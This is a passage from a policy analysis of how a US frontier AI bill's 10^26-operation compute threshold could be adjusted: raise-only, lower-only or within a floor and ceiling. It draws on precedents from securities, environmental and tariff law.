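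California could argue for a narrower reading, under which a state may again require transparency and audits for a model once it drops below the federal threshold. Section 9 blocks state rules in those two areas only for "catastrophic risks," and under this bill only a frontier model can present one. The argument is weaker for incident reporting, because section 9 blocks state rules on "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" whether or not the incident involves catastrophic risk. Even if California won on transparency and auditing, it probably couldn't require the developer to report stolen weights.

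An injured person could still sue under ordinary state law, because Section 9 preserves generally applicable state laws. It also preserves laws that protect minors and rules for those who use AI systems. The emergency provisions extend to some models below the threshold. An order against a frontier model automatically covers later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, which would include many distilled ones. But the order binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it does not help if an unrelated company does the distilling. It also does not help if the original model was never above the threshold.

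Congress could close the gap by limiting section 9 to frontier models. State law would then apply to any model the Under Secretary exempted by raising the threshold. Developers would also have less reason to lobby for an increase, because many of them would have to follow several state laws instead of one federal law.

### The June draft and Trahan's revision

The bill grew out of a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026. That draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. But its lowest tier had a revenue test. A company counted as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue in the previous calendar year was more than $50 million, and as a large frontier developer only if it was more than $500 million.

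In July the sponsors removed the revenue test from the lowest tier, so a startup with no customers would come under the act with its first model above 10^26. The compute threshold is now the only thing keeping small developers out. That may be why the sponsors didn't want an agency to lower it.

The July bill also treats state law differently. The June draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Section 9 of the July bill displaces state law on fewer subjects but has no end date. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, welcomed the "narrower preemption" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. But if the agency mistakenly raised the threshold and exempted a model, an end date might be more useful than narrower preemption, because state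 law could eventually apply to that model again.

The two versions also rely on different offices. The June draft would have made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent part of the Commerce Department and required its director to monitor trends in AI progress, which a threshold review needs to take into account. The July bill relies on the new Under Secretary instead. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, predicts "an unprepared, underpowered office" with fewer resources than the center would have had. If the office can't test models or estimate compute by itself, it will depend on developers for the evidence it uses to decide whether to release them from the law.

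Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer preempts stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Hashim and colleagues don't say whether the raise-only clause remains. If it does, raising the threshold would do less damage than under the July text, because the model with 4 × 10^26 operations would still be above the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. But the state laws wouldn't replace the federal power to halt that model in an emergency.

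### Raise-only powers in financial law

Congress has given financial regulators similar powers. Since 1996, the Investment Advisers Act has divided investment advisers between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the states. Section 203A put the dividing line at $25 million in assets under management, "or such higher amount as the Commission may, by rule, deem appropriate."

The SEC used this power cautiously. In 1997 it made registration compulsory only from $30 million and let advisers between $25 million and $30 million choose, so an adviser near the line didn't have to change regulators every time the market moved. Congress made the big change itself in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which sent most advisers with less than $100 million to the states and included another "such higher amount" clause. The following year the SEC raised the threshold for compulsory registration to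 $110 million.

These increases, of 20% and 10%, are much smaller than the tenfold steps in debates about compute. But the SEC was under less one-sided pressure than the Under Secretary would be. An adviser that left the federal system generally came under a state regulator, and some preferred to stay because federal registration spared them from registering in several states. Under section 9 of the July bill, an AI developer released from federal duties might have no other frontier regulator.

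The Advisers Act is also worded more clearly than section 3(f). "Such higher amount" means higher than the figure in the statute, so the SEC could presumably reverse an increase as long as the threshold didn't fall below that figure.

Section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act, as passed in 2010, gave the Federal Reserve a much narrower raise-only power. It directed the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve could raise that threshold for some of these standards, such as the "living wills" in which a bank plans for its own failure, but only if the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, recommended it. It could not raise the threshold for the basic standards on capital and liquidity.

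The council appears never to have made such a recommendation, and Congress eventually raised the threshold itself in 2018. Requiring a second body's approval may have made the power too hard to use. The other limit would suit AI better. Congress could let the Under Secretary raise the threshold for reports and audits but keep incident reporting and emergency orders at 10^26 for everyone. Developers would have less paperwork, and the government could still learn about a theft or stop a dangerous model.

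### Raising a number without permission

An agency can't raise a statute's threshold unless the statute gives it the power to. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to raise one without that power in 2010. The Clean Air Act requires permits for facilities that could emit more than 100 or 250 tons a year of an air pollutant, depending on the permit and the kind of facility. Those thresholds make sense for pollutants such as sulfur dioxide, but even a fairly ordinary building can emit that much carbon dioxide. So when the EPA began to treat greenhouse gases as pollutants under the permit programs, far more facilities exceeded the thresholds.

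The EPA estimated that applications for construction permits would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, and the number of facilities needing operating permits from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million. It therefore wrote a rule that generally set the threshold for greenhouse gases at 100,000 tons.

The Supreme Court rejected this in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014). Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion held that an agency cannot rewrite clear numbers in a statute to make a program workable. He reasoned that the EPA's need to do so suggested it had misread the statute, and that greenhouse gases alone could not trigger the permit requirement. The EPA could still require greenhouse gas controls at facilities that needed permits anyway because of other pollutants. Those facilities produced about 83% of the emissions at issue, while the EPA's rule would have covered 86%.

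The EPA couldn't defend its rule as a decision not to enforce the law against small facilities, either. It had tried to change what the law required, and private citizens could sue to enforce the original requirement. An AI agency with a fixed threshold would have much the same problem. If a threshold of 10^26 came to cover hundreds of harmless models, the agency could decline to pursue their developers, but the developers would still be breaking the law. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could sue them for penalties of up to $1 million a day. With express power to raise the threshold, the agency could lawfully exempt these developers. The ruling against the EPA would also count heavily against an Under Secretary who tried to lower the threshold under a clause that permits only increases.

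### The case for raise-only

A raise-only power makes the law predictable for small developers. A startup planning a run of 8 × 10^25 operations can raise money and order chips without worrying that a new administration will bring it under the law by regulation. The startup could still come under the law after release, because later fine-tuning counts toward the total and can push a model over the threshold. A company that modifies someone else's open model may have to count the original training run too. Congress could also protect a startup's plans by, for example, applying a lower threshold only to training runs that begin a year or more after the change.

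The design also prevents the agency from extending the law further than Congress intended. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, one of the Republican sponsors, describing the bill as focusing "only on the handful of companies" at the front of the field. Because coverage brings heavy fines and a possible emergency shutdown, Congress can reasonably keep the decision to expand it. But a ban on lowering the threshold also rules out justified expansions. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could design a pandemic virus, the Under Secretary would have no power to cover it.

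Supporters can also cite Epoch AI's central forecast that the number of models above 10^26 will grow to about 80 by the end of 2027. An agency that can't raise the threshold may spend its time on models that nobody worries about. But the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier is fairly cheap to comply with, since it mostly requires a report on each new model and notice of safety incidents. The expensive duties depend on dollar limits, which the Under Secretary can raise separately. Raising those limits would usually be the better way to give relief to companies above them, because their models would stay within reach of an emergency order.

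If the threshold does become too high, Congress can lower it by statute. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that Obernolte and Trahan took only seven weeks to get from the discussion draft to a bill. But introducing a bill is easier than passing one, and Congress has not passed this one. Congress would also need to find out that the threshold was too high, and section 3(f) doesn't require anyone to tell it. The simplest fix is to have the two-year review consider both raising and lowering the threshold. The Under Secretary could then raise the threshold by rule but would have to report to Congress, with evidence, when a lower one would be better.

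### The case against it

The main objection is that dangerous models will take less compute to train over time, and the Under Secretary won't be able to lower the threshold to cover them. A developer might use fewer than 10^26 operations to train a model that matches the most dangerous model of two years earlier, and would not have to report it before release. Defenders can reply that the government will still get some warning, since the first model with a new dangerous ability will probably be a large one.

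That reply is reasonable for a law meant to provide early warning. It is much weaker for a law meant to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, since a warning about the first dangerous model imposes no duties on the developer of the tenth. The reply also depends on the threshold staying near 10^26. Each increase lets developers train larger models without reporting them, and if the Under Secretary raises the threshold faster than training runs grow, even the first dangerous model may fall below it.

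A raise-only power also makes lobbying one-sided. When an agency can move a threshold in either direction, a developer that asks for a review risks a stricter rule. Under section 3(f), the developer risks only a refusal from the Under Secretary, and it can try again at the next review or under the next administration. Safety groups can oppose an increase but can't ask the agency to lower the threshold, so even if they win every time, the law covers no more than it did at the start.

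Developers will want different numbers raised. A company whose models are far above 10^26 gains nothing from a small increase in the compute threshold and may prefer its smaller rivals to stay covered. It has more to gain from higher dollar figures, especially for the top tier, where licensed verifiers are involved. The Under Secretary should therefore expect small firms to ask for a higher compute threshold and large ones to ask for higher dollar figures.

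Notice and comment and the duty to publish reasons give some protection against this, but how much depends on whether anyone outside the industry has the evidence to challenge an increase. Heim and Koessler would raise a threshold if the models just above it were found to be harmless, and Congress could make that finding a condition for an increase. Before raising the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27, for example, the Under Secretary would have to publish test results for the models between the two numbers. A developer that wanted its model to be exempt would then have a reason to let someone test it.

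## Giving the agency power only to lower the threshold

Under a lower-only power, the number in the statute is the highest the agency may ever use. Congress might write "10^26 operations, or such lower number as the agency sets by rule." The agency could then bring a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations under the law, but it couldn't release one trained with 2 × 10^26. If T* is again the number that best separates dangerous models from harmless ones, the best the agency can do is

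min(10^26, T*)

Power only to lower the threshold suits a law meant to cover every model above a fixed level of dangerous capability. If tests show that a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the agency can lower the threshold to cover models trained with that much compute without waiting for Congress. Developers also gain nothing by lobbying the agency for a threshold above 10^26, since it cannot raise the threshold.

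Developers can still press the agency to leave them just outside the law or to cover their smaller rivals. An agency that writes the counting rules could also exempt models without changing the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a fifth of them in reinforcement learning. If the agency stops counting reinforcement learning, the total drops to 9.6 × 10^25 and the law no longer covers the model.

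SB 53, SB 1047, Biden's executive order and the FRONTIER Act as introduced all took other approaches. The closest precedent for a lower-only power is one Congress created in securities law in 1975.

### The $100 million threshold in section 13(f)

Section 13(f) of the Securities Exchange Act requires large investment managers, such as those that run mutual funds and hedge funds, to publicly report which stocks they hold every quarter, on Form 13F. It applies to managers with at least $100 million in certain U.S.-listed stocks "or such lesser amount" as the SEC sets by rule, but the SEC can't set the threshold below $10 million.

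Congress wanted to cover most institutional stockholdings while burdening few firms. According to the SEC's *Reporting Threshold for Institutional Investment Managers* (2020), a Senate committee expected filings from about 300 managers, who together held about 75% of the value of all institutional stockholdings. The SEC adopted the $100 million threshold in 1978 and has never lowered it.

The SEC didn't need to lower the threshold, because the stock market grew about 36-fold between 1975 and 2018, which put thousands of smaller managers above it. By the end of 2018, 5,089 managers were filing. The SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Extension* (2025) gives an average of 28,925 holdings reports a year over the three years to December 2024. At four reports a year each, that is about 7,200 managers, or 24 times as many as the committee expected.

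Growth in training runs would have the same effect on a compute threshold, much sooner. At Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year, the largest runs grow 36-fold in a little over two years. Coverage would therefore expand even if the agency never used its power to lower the threshold.

### The SEC's attempt to raise it

In July 2020 the SEC proposed to raise the threshold to $3.5 billion, which was about the same share of the stock market in 2018 as $100 million had been in 1975. The change would have exempted 89% of filers. Because the largest managers hold most of the stock, the remaining 550 would still have reported 91% of the dollar value.

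The SEC also considered other ways of bringing the 1975 figure up to date:

| Basis for the adjustment | Threshold, rounded | Managers still filing | Reported value still covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending price index | $400 million | 2,188 | 98.1% |
| Consumer price index | $500 million | 1,904 | 97.6% |
| Size of the stock market | $3.5 billion | 550 | 90.8% |
| Stock market returns, with dividends reinvested | $9.5 billion | about 290 | 84.8% |

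The highest figure is almost 24 times the lowest. The SEC chose the size of the market because the Senate committee had wanted to reach "the largest institutional investment managers," and the SEC took that to mean large relative to the market.

That was a sensible reading of what the committee wanted, but the statute seemed to allow only decreases. The SEC's proposal described section 13(f) as authorizing a threshold "of at least $100,000,000 or such lesser amount." Crigger (2020) points out in *Legal Questions Circle SEC's 13F Plan* that this shortened quotation seems to make $100 million the minimum threshold. In the full sentence, "at least" describes how much stock a manager must hold. A drafter can avoid the ambiguity in a compute statute by adding a separate sentence: "The agency may not set a number higher than 10^26."

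The SEC also quoted the Senate committee's 1975 report, which described the agency as having "authority to raise or lower" the threshold. Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, found in *The SEC's Proposal To Raise The § 13(f) Reporting Threshold* that the committee was discussing an earlier version of the bill. The Senate's bill said "such other amount," but the House changed "other" to "lesser," and the committee that reconciled the two bills kept the House's wording. The history the SEC relied on therefore suggests that Congress considered giving it power to move the threshold in both directions and rejected the idea.

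Four Democratic senators made a similar case in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2020). They noted that another passage in the same 1975 report mentioned only a power to lower the threshold. In 2010, the SEC's Inspector General had also advised the agency to consider asking Congress to change the law to raise the threshold, and SEC staff had agreed.

The SEC's better argument was that section 13(f) separately lets it exempt "any manager or class of managers." On this theory, it could keep the formal threshold at $100 million but exempt all managers with less than $3.5 billion. Allison Herren Lee, an SEC commissioner who opposed the plan, objected that this would "rewrite the statute to reflect the opposite meaning from its plain language."

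The EPA had no comparable power to exempt small polluters when it tried to raise the Clean Air Act's thresholds, so the SEC's position was somewhat stronger. Platt still told Crigger that the SEC would probably lose in court. The SEC might do worse today, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. But no court ever ruled on the SEC's theory, so an AI agency with the power only to lower a threshold and a general power to exempt could try the same thing unless the statute prohibited it.

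### Who defended the low threshold

Analysts at Goldman Sachs counted 2,238 letters against the proposal and 24 in favor, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC reportedly shelving proposed change to stock reporting threshold*. Ford, CVS Health and hundreds of other listed companies opposed it, largely because they use the reports to see who owns their shares.

Some of the objections came from the industry that would have benefited. Neudata reports that two hedge fund trade groups criticized the increase, and that one of them, MFA, contrasted the "relatively small" direct savings with the harm of losing the information. The Investment Adviser Association wanted some relief for small managers but thought $3.5 billion was too high. It suggested $500 million, according to InvestmentNews' *Critics pummel SEC effort to boost reporting threshold for money managers*.

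The SEC reportedly shelved the plan, though it continued to call the threshold "outdated." The threshold was still $100 million in July 2025, so the SEC had spent years with a number it believed was wrong and probably could not lawfully correct.

The letters also show that the extra coverage had benefits Congress hadn't planned. As the number of filers grew, companies, researchers and other investors found uses for the data, and they didn't want to lose it. Reports on smaller AI models could gain unexpected users too, such as insurers or hospitals deciding which models to rely on. That would make the wide coverage more valuable, but also harder to cut back even when it no longer served the law's purpose.

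The SEC has more freedom with Form PF, a confidential report on private funds, because rules rather than a statute set the filing threshold. In April 2026 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, proposed raising the threshold from $150 million to $1 billion. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the share of SEC-registered advisers required to file would fall from 70% to 40%, while the share of private fund assets covered would fall only from 96% to 94%. The proposal was not final as of September 1, according to HedgeCo.Net's *The SEC and CFTC Pushed Amended Form PF Compliance to July 1* (2026). Agencies with this freedom can correct a threshold that covers too many firms, but they can also release firms that the public would be better off watching, which a lower-only power prevents.

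### Standards that an agency can never weaken

Under Section 13(f), the SEC can set a new threshold as long as it doesn't exceed the $100 million in the statute. The SEC could therefore presumably lower the threshold to $50 million and later return it to $100 million. Under other statutes, an agency can only make a standard stricter than the one already in force, so it can't loosen a standard it has tightened. A compute clause that let an agency "reduce the threshold then in effect" would work the same way, and if the agency lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, only Congress could restore the old number.

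Similarly, federal law bars the Department of Energy from amending an appliance efficiency standard to let a product use more energy or be less efficient. In January 2001, the outgoing Clinton administration issued a rule that required new central air conditioners to be 30% more efficient. The Bush administration postponed the rule and then replaced it with one that required a 20% improvement.

In *NRDC v. Abraham* (2004), a federal appeals court held that the department couldn't weaken the stricter standard, even though it had not taken effect. The court ruled that the ban on weakening the standard applied from the day the department published it in the Federal Register. An AI agency under a similar clause would therefore need to be sure of a lower threshold before publishing it, even if developers had a year to prepare.

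The Safe Drinking Water Act has a similar rule. When the EPA revises a limit on a contaminant, the new limit must protect people's health at least as well as the old one. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that has gone to court to defend limits on PFAS, concludes in *What to Expect in Key EPA Cases on PFAS and Lead in Drinking Water* that the EPA can't simply repeal or weaken an existing standard.

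A dispute over PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, is now testing how strong that protection is. In 2024 the EPA set limits covering six of them, and water utilities and industry groups sued. In September 2025, under a new administration, the EPA said it would defend the limits on two, PFOA and PFOS, but wanted the court to strike down the other four. According to MG+M's *DC Panel Puts the Brakes on EPA’s Attempt to Undo PFAS MCLs*, the agency argued that it had issued those four improperly. If that is right, removing them doesn't weaken a valid standard.

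In January 2026 the court refused to strike down the four limits without full argument, because the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action," according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Denies EPA Bid to Drop Four PFAS Drinking Water Limits* (2026). Liskow's *D.C. Circuit Rejects EPA’s Bid to Partially Vacate PFAS Drinking Water Rule* suggests that the judges may have been skeptical of the EPA's attempt to do through litigation what the statute might not let it do by rule. The firm points to *NRDC v. Regan*, in which the same court recently limited the EPA's ability to withdraw a final determination under the act.

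In February the EPA asked the court to split off the dispute over the four limits and pause it. The agency was preparing a rule to withdraw the limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Tries New Strategy to Pull Four PFAS Water Limits From Case* (2026). The court refused in March, as Fox Rothschild reports. By August the EPA had proposed to rescind the limits, and the case was still pending, according to Stinson's *Unanimous DC Circuit Ruling Keeps PFOA and PFOS Forever Chemicals Within CERCLA’s Reach*.

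The same could happen to a compute threshold. Suppose one administration lowers it from 10^26 to 10^25 and developers sue. The next administration may have no power to raise it, but it could stop defending the rule and tell the court that its predecessor had skipped a required step. If the court agreed, 10^26 would return. A ban on weakening therefore depends on the agency following the required procedure for each reduction. It also works better when someone other than the agency, such as NRDC in the PFAS case, can defend the rule.

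### Caution when a mistake is permanent

An agency that can't reverse a reduction has good reason to delay it. Suppose it is considering a cut from 10^26 to 10^25 under a law that will last ten years. The cut prevents one unit of harm a year if it is right and wastes one unit of money a year if it is wrong. The agency will find out which is true in two years, whether or not it acts now. The probability that the cut is right is p.

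If the agency can return to 10^26, acting now instead of waiting gains two more years of protection if the cut is right and wastes two years of money if it is wrong. It should act now if

2p > 2(1 − p), or p > 1/2

If the cut is permanent, being wrong wastes money for all ten years, so it should act now only if

2p > 10(1 − p), or p > 5/6

The permanent version requires the agency to be 83% sure instead of 50%. Estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient range from twofold to fiftyfold a year, so an honest official will rarely be that sure.

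The agency needs less confidence if the harm is much larger than the cost. If a correct cut prevents ten units of harm a year, the agency should act on a 9% chance of being right when it can reverse the cut, and on a 33% chance when it can't. The agency could reasonably make even a permanent cut to stop a novice from building a biological weapon. But it will see the cost to developers immediately, and may never be able to show that the cut prevented a weapon.

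Permanence can also encourage haste. An administration about to leave office has more reason to tighten a standard if its successor can't loosen it, which may be part of why the Clinton administration finished its air conditioner rule in its last days. An agency that can't raise the threshold again after lowering it might therefore hesitate for years, then lower it just before an election changes who is in charge.

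Making reductions reversible removes the main reason to hesitate, but it doesn't guarantee that the agency will act. The SEC could presumably have reversed a reduction in the Form 13F threshold, and it still never made one. For compute, the wording "such lower number as the agency sets by rule" is still better than a clause that makes reductions permanent. The agency could return to 10^26 if the newly covered models proved harmless, but even a captured agency couldn't raise the threshold above that.

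### Whether cheap reports make over-coverage bearable

The more firms a law covers, the harder it is to enforce. The SEC's Inspector General found that no division regularly reviewed the data on Form 13F and that no office considered this its job, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Many errors went unnoticed unless a reader happened to spot one and call the SEC. The growth in the number of filers may not have caused this, since the SEC might also have neglected 300 filers. But unread reports would be a more serious problem for an AI agency, because one of them might describe a model that helped a tester plan a biological attack.

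Supporters of a lower-only power can reply that reports are cheap. The SEC estimated in 2025 that a holdings report takes two hours and costs about $850, so four reports a year cost roughly $3,400. Its 2020 proposal put the cost for smaller managers at $15,000 to $30,000 a year, but Commissioner Lee said this was several times what the SEC's earlier method would have given. A comment letter, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC’s Proposed Reporting Threshold for Institutional Investment Managers* (2020), calculated that even a $21,000 saving was only 0.004% of the average affected manager's assets.

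At these prices, a law can cover 24 times as many firms as Congress expected without doing them much harm. The same may be true of the FRONTIER Act's basic reporting duties. A report on a model costs more than a list of stocks, especially if the developer has to run new tests, but it still costs little compared with a 10^26 training run.

The reply gets weaker as the threshold falls. A hundred chips running at 10^15 operations per second could perform 10^23 operations in under two weeks, so at that level the report might cost more than the training. Publishing a report can also harm a company more than preparing it does. The SEC worried that rivals would copy small managers' trades, and managers with less than $3.5 billion in reported holdings filed about three-quarters of all requests to keep holdings confidential, although they held only 9% of the reported value. A small AI lab might similarly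 worry about revealing how it trained a model, but the agency could ease that worry by keeping some details confidential.

The low cost of reporting also doesn't justify letting the agency lower a threshold that triggers more expensive duties. Section 13(f) never required a manager to get permission before buying a stock. Under a permit law such as the Center for AI Policy's bill, a mistaken reduction could keep a harmless product off the market. Congress could let the agency lower the threshold for reports and incident notices, but not the one for permits and outside audits.

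## Setting a floor and a ceiling

A band lets an agency move the compute threshold both up and down, but only between a floor and a ceiling that the legislature has fixed. Suppose Congress sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and allows the agency any number from 10^25 to 10^27. If T* is once more the number that best separates dangerous models from harmless ones, the best the agency can do is

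min(ceiling, max(floor, T*))

The agency can lower the threshold to match a T* of 3 × 10^25 or raise it to match a T* of 4 × 10^26. A raise-only or lower-only power would allow just one of these changes. But if T* is 10^24, the agency can lower the threshold only to 10^25, so the law doesn't cover the dangerous models between those two values.

The floor also protects people who would otherwise have to trust the agency. A university group training a model with 5 × 10^24 operations knows that no official can bring the model under the law. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on that group's draft, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) recommend narrowing an agency's options for this reason. They explain that legislators who fear overreach usually worry that a law on extreme risks will end up regulating mundane chatbots or suddenly cover several orders of magnitude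 more models.

### Ways to write the limits

The simplest band is a pair of numbers, such as "not less than 10^25 nor more than 10^27." Anyone can check whether the agency has stayed within it. The numbers go out of date as a fixed threshold does, but later.

Congress could instead limit the size of each change, for example to a factor of three per rule. An agency could still make a larger change through a series of rules. Moving from 10^26 to 10^25 would take three, and the wording would allow the agency to issue all three on the same day. A yearly limit would prevent that if the clause measured each change from the threshold in force twelve months earlier.

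These limits should be written as factors, not percentages. Raising a number by 50% multiplies it by 1.5, whereas cutting it by 50% divides it by 2, so a limit of "50 percent either way" lets the agency lower a threshold by a larger factor than it can raise it. Percentages don't work for the large changes that compute thresholds need, because a tenfold increase is 900% but no cut can exceed 100%.

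The floor and ceiling can also move by formula. Congress might keep the threshold between a hundredth and a tenth of the largest known training run, but one developer with an enormous run could raise both limits. The automatic threshold that Kumar and Manning tested has the same weakness. A formula based on the calendar avoids this problem because nobody can manipulate the date, but Congress has to guess the rate of change in advance.

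One band may not suit every kind of model. Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, far below a floor of 10^25. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold took very little compute compared with a frontier language model, and that in some fields dangerous models may need so little that a compute threshold barely restricts them. A drafter concerned about such models should give them a separate band or a test that doesn't depend on compute.

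### How long a tenfold band lasts

If the right number changes by a factor of r each year, and the agency may move the threshold by a total factor of w in that direction, the room runs out after

log w ÷ log r

years. The table applies this to the growth and efficiency rates estimated earlier, starting from 10^26.

| What the threshold follows | Yearly change | Years a tenfold limit lasts | Years a thousandfold limit lasts | Room needed for five years |
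|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest runs, if they grow only as fast as new chip capacity | × 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | about 100-fold |
| Largest runs, central estimate | × 5 | 1.4 | 4.3 | about 3,100-fold |
| Fixed capability, from prices | ÷ 3 | 2.1 | 6.3 | about 240-fold |
| Fixed capability, from benchmarks | ÷ 6 | 1.3 | 3.9 | about 7,800-fold |
| Fixed capability, Epoch AI's best guess | ÷ 10 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 100,000-fold |

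At most of these rates, an agency that can raise or lower the threshold up to tenfold would reach one end of that range in about one to two years. It would take only two and a half years even under the older estimate in *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. A single discovery could push the agency to the limit sooner. The same article reports that many techniques applied after pre-training improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase.

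Reaching the end of the band is tolerable. The threshold stays there, closer to the right number than 10^26 was, and Congress has to decide whether to allow further change. A legislature that wants to revisit the question every two years might deliberately choose a tenfold band.

A band that lasts five years is harder for a legislature to set. For the threshold to follow the largest training runs at fivefold yearly growth, the ceiling has to be about 3 × 10^29. For it to follow a fixed capability at a sixfold yearly gain, the floor has to be about 10^22. A band that wide would hardly limit anything. A compromise is to let the threshold move a thousandfold in either direction, from 10^23 to 10^29, which lasts five years as long as neither rate is above about fourfold a year.

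Under the compromise, the agency could raise the threshold to 10^29 on its first day. That would exempt every known model, including Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and in effect repeal the law with a single rule. A ceiling of 10^27 would still let the agency exempt them all. At the other end, the agency could lower the threshold to 10^23 and cover hundreds of models at once, since more than 200 had already passed that level when *The Role of Compute Thresholds* appeared. A floor of 10^25 is much safer. On Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2026, lowering the threshold to that floor would roughly triple the number of covered models, from 24 to 77.

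So a pair of fixed numbers can't be both tight enough for the present and roomy enough for five years from now.

### Three times per rule

A limit on each change deals with this better. Suppose the agency may change the threshold by at most a factor of three per rule and issues one rule a year. After five years, the threshold could have risen as high as 2.4 × 10^28 or fallen as low as 4 × 10^23. But it couldn't have risen above 3 × 10^26 in the first year, so Grok 4 would still have been covered.

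In the first two years, the tenfold band lets the agency change the threshold more than the threefold limit does. If the right number falls sixfold in a year, to 1.7 × 10^25, an agency with the band can lower the threshold to match, while an agency with the threefold limit can lower it only to 3.3 × 10^25. From the third year on, the threefold limit allows more change. If the right number kept falling sixfold a year for five years, the threshold would be 32 times too high under the threefold limit and almost 800 times too high under the band.

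The comparison depends on how often the agency acts. If it issues a rule only every two years, the interval between reviews in the FRONTIER Act, it can move the threshold only ninefold in five years, less than the tenfold band allows. If it issues four rules in one year, it can move the threshold 81-fold. A drafter who limits each rule therefore also needs to say how often the agency may issue one.

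Congress could get much the same protection with less procedure by letting the band widen with time. For example, the floor could be 10^26 ÷ 4^t and the ceiling 10^26 × 4^t, where t is the number of years since enactment:

| Years since enactment | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 |
| 5 | 1 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^29 |

The range in which the agency can set the threshold widens about as fast as the uncertainty grows, and the agency keeps any part of that range it hasn't used. Two additions would help. The floor could start at 10^25, so that the agency can respond if someone finds a way in the first year to train a dangerous model with much less compute. Because the largest runs may stop growing while the ceiling keeps rising, the clause could also forbid any increase in the threshold that would leave fewer than, say, three developers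 covered.

### The $100 million test in SB 1047

A legislature can also limit the agency with a dollar figure. California's vetoed SB 1047 did this, although accounts disagree about how much power the state's Government Operations Agency would have had. Arnold and Bernardo write that updating was "notably absent from the final draft," apart from an adjustment for inflation. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, the agency could have adjusted the compute threshold from 2027.

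The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses, confirms the blog's account. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the agency "shall issue regulations to update" two compute thresholds, 10^26 operations for training a new model and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model into a new covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models must approve each regulation. If the agency adopts none, the original thresholds stay in force.

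Arnold and Bernardo's description is true only of the dollar figures. The $100 million cost test used the average market price of cloud computing when training began, and the bill let the amount change only with California's consumer price index. The California State Assembly had already said in an analysis of an earlier version that only future legislation could change the $100 million.

The bill put no floor or ceiling on the compute number itself. In practice the cost test supplied a floor, and the effective threshold was

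max(the agency's number, the compute that $100 million buys)

Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Then $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the agency had lowered its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, the only additional models covered would have been those trained with between 7 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

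Lowering the number would soon have had no effect. If cloud prices follow Epoch AI's estimate that chips deliver 49% more computing per dollar each year, $100 million buys more than 10^26 operations after one year and about 5 × 10^26 after five. The floor would have risen every year while the compute needed for a dangerous model fell. The agency could still have raised its number as far as its standards and the board allowed. So the bill appeared to let the agency move the number both ways, but within about a year the agency would have been able to do almost nothing but raise it.

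The agency had a little more room to lower the separate compute threshold for fine-tuned models. The cost threshold for those models was $10 million, which buys about 7 × 10^24 operations at the same price, so the agency could have lowered the compute threshold about fourfold before the cost threshold became the limit.

The cost test was meant to exempt small companies, and supporters could cite it when critics called the bill a threat to startups. But it would also have exempted a rich company's cheap models. Congress could do better by using a dollar figure to limit how far the agency can raise the compute threshold: "The agency may not exempt a model that cost more than $500 million to train." As prices fall, $500 million would buy about 50% more compute each year, so the limit would still rise. But the largest training runs have been growing much faster, so it would probably keep the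 most expensive models covered.

### The tariff band of 1922

The Tariff Act of 1922 set a floor and a ceiling for thousands of import duties at once. Section 315 let the President raise or lower a duty by up to 50% if the six-member Tariff Commission found, after an investigation, that the existing duty didn't equalize the costs of production at home and in the main competing country. The limit applied to the rate in the act, so two increases in a row couldn't add up to more than 50%. The President also couldn't impose a duty on goods that Congress had left duty-free, or remove a duty entirely.

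By December 1929 the President had changed the duties on 38 commodities, according to the U.S. Tariff Commission's *Thirteenth Annual Report* (1930). He had raised 33 and lowered 5. The report's list of changes shows how far he went:

| Change | Commodities |
|---|---|
| Increase of the full 50% | about 20 |
| Smaller increase | about 9 |
| Increase through a new way of valuing the goods | 4 |
| Cut of the full 50% | 5 |
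| Smaller cut | 0 |

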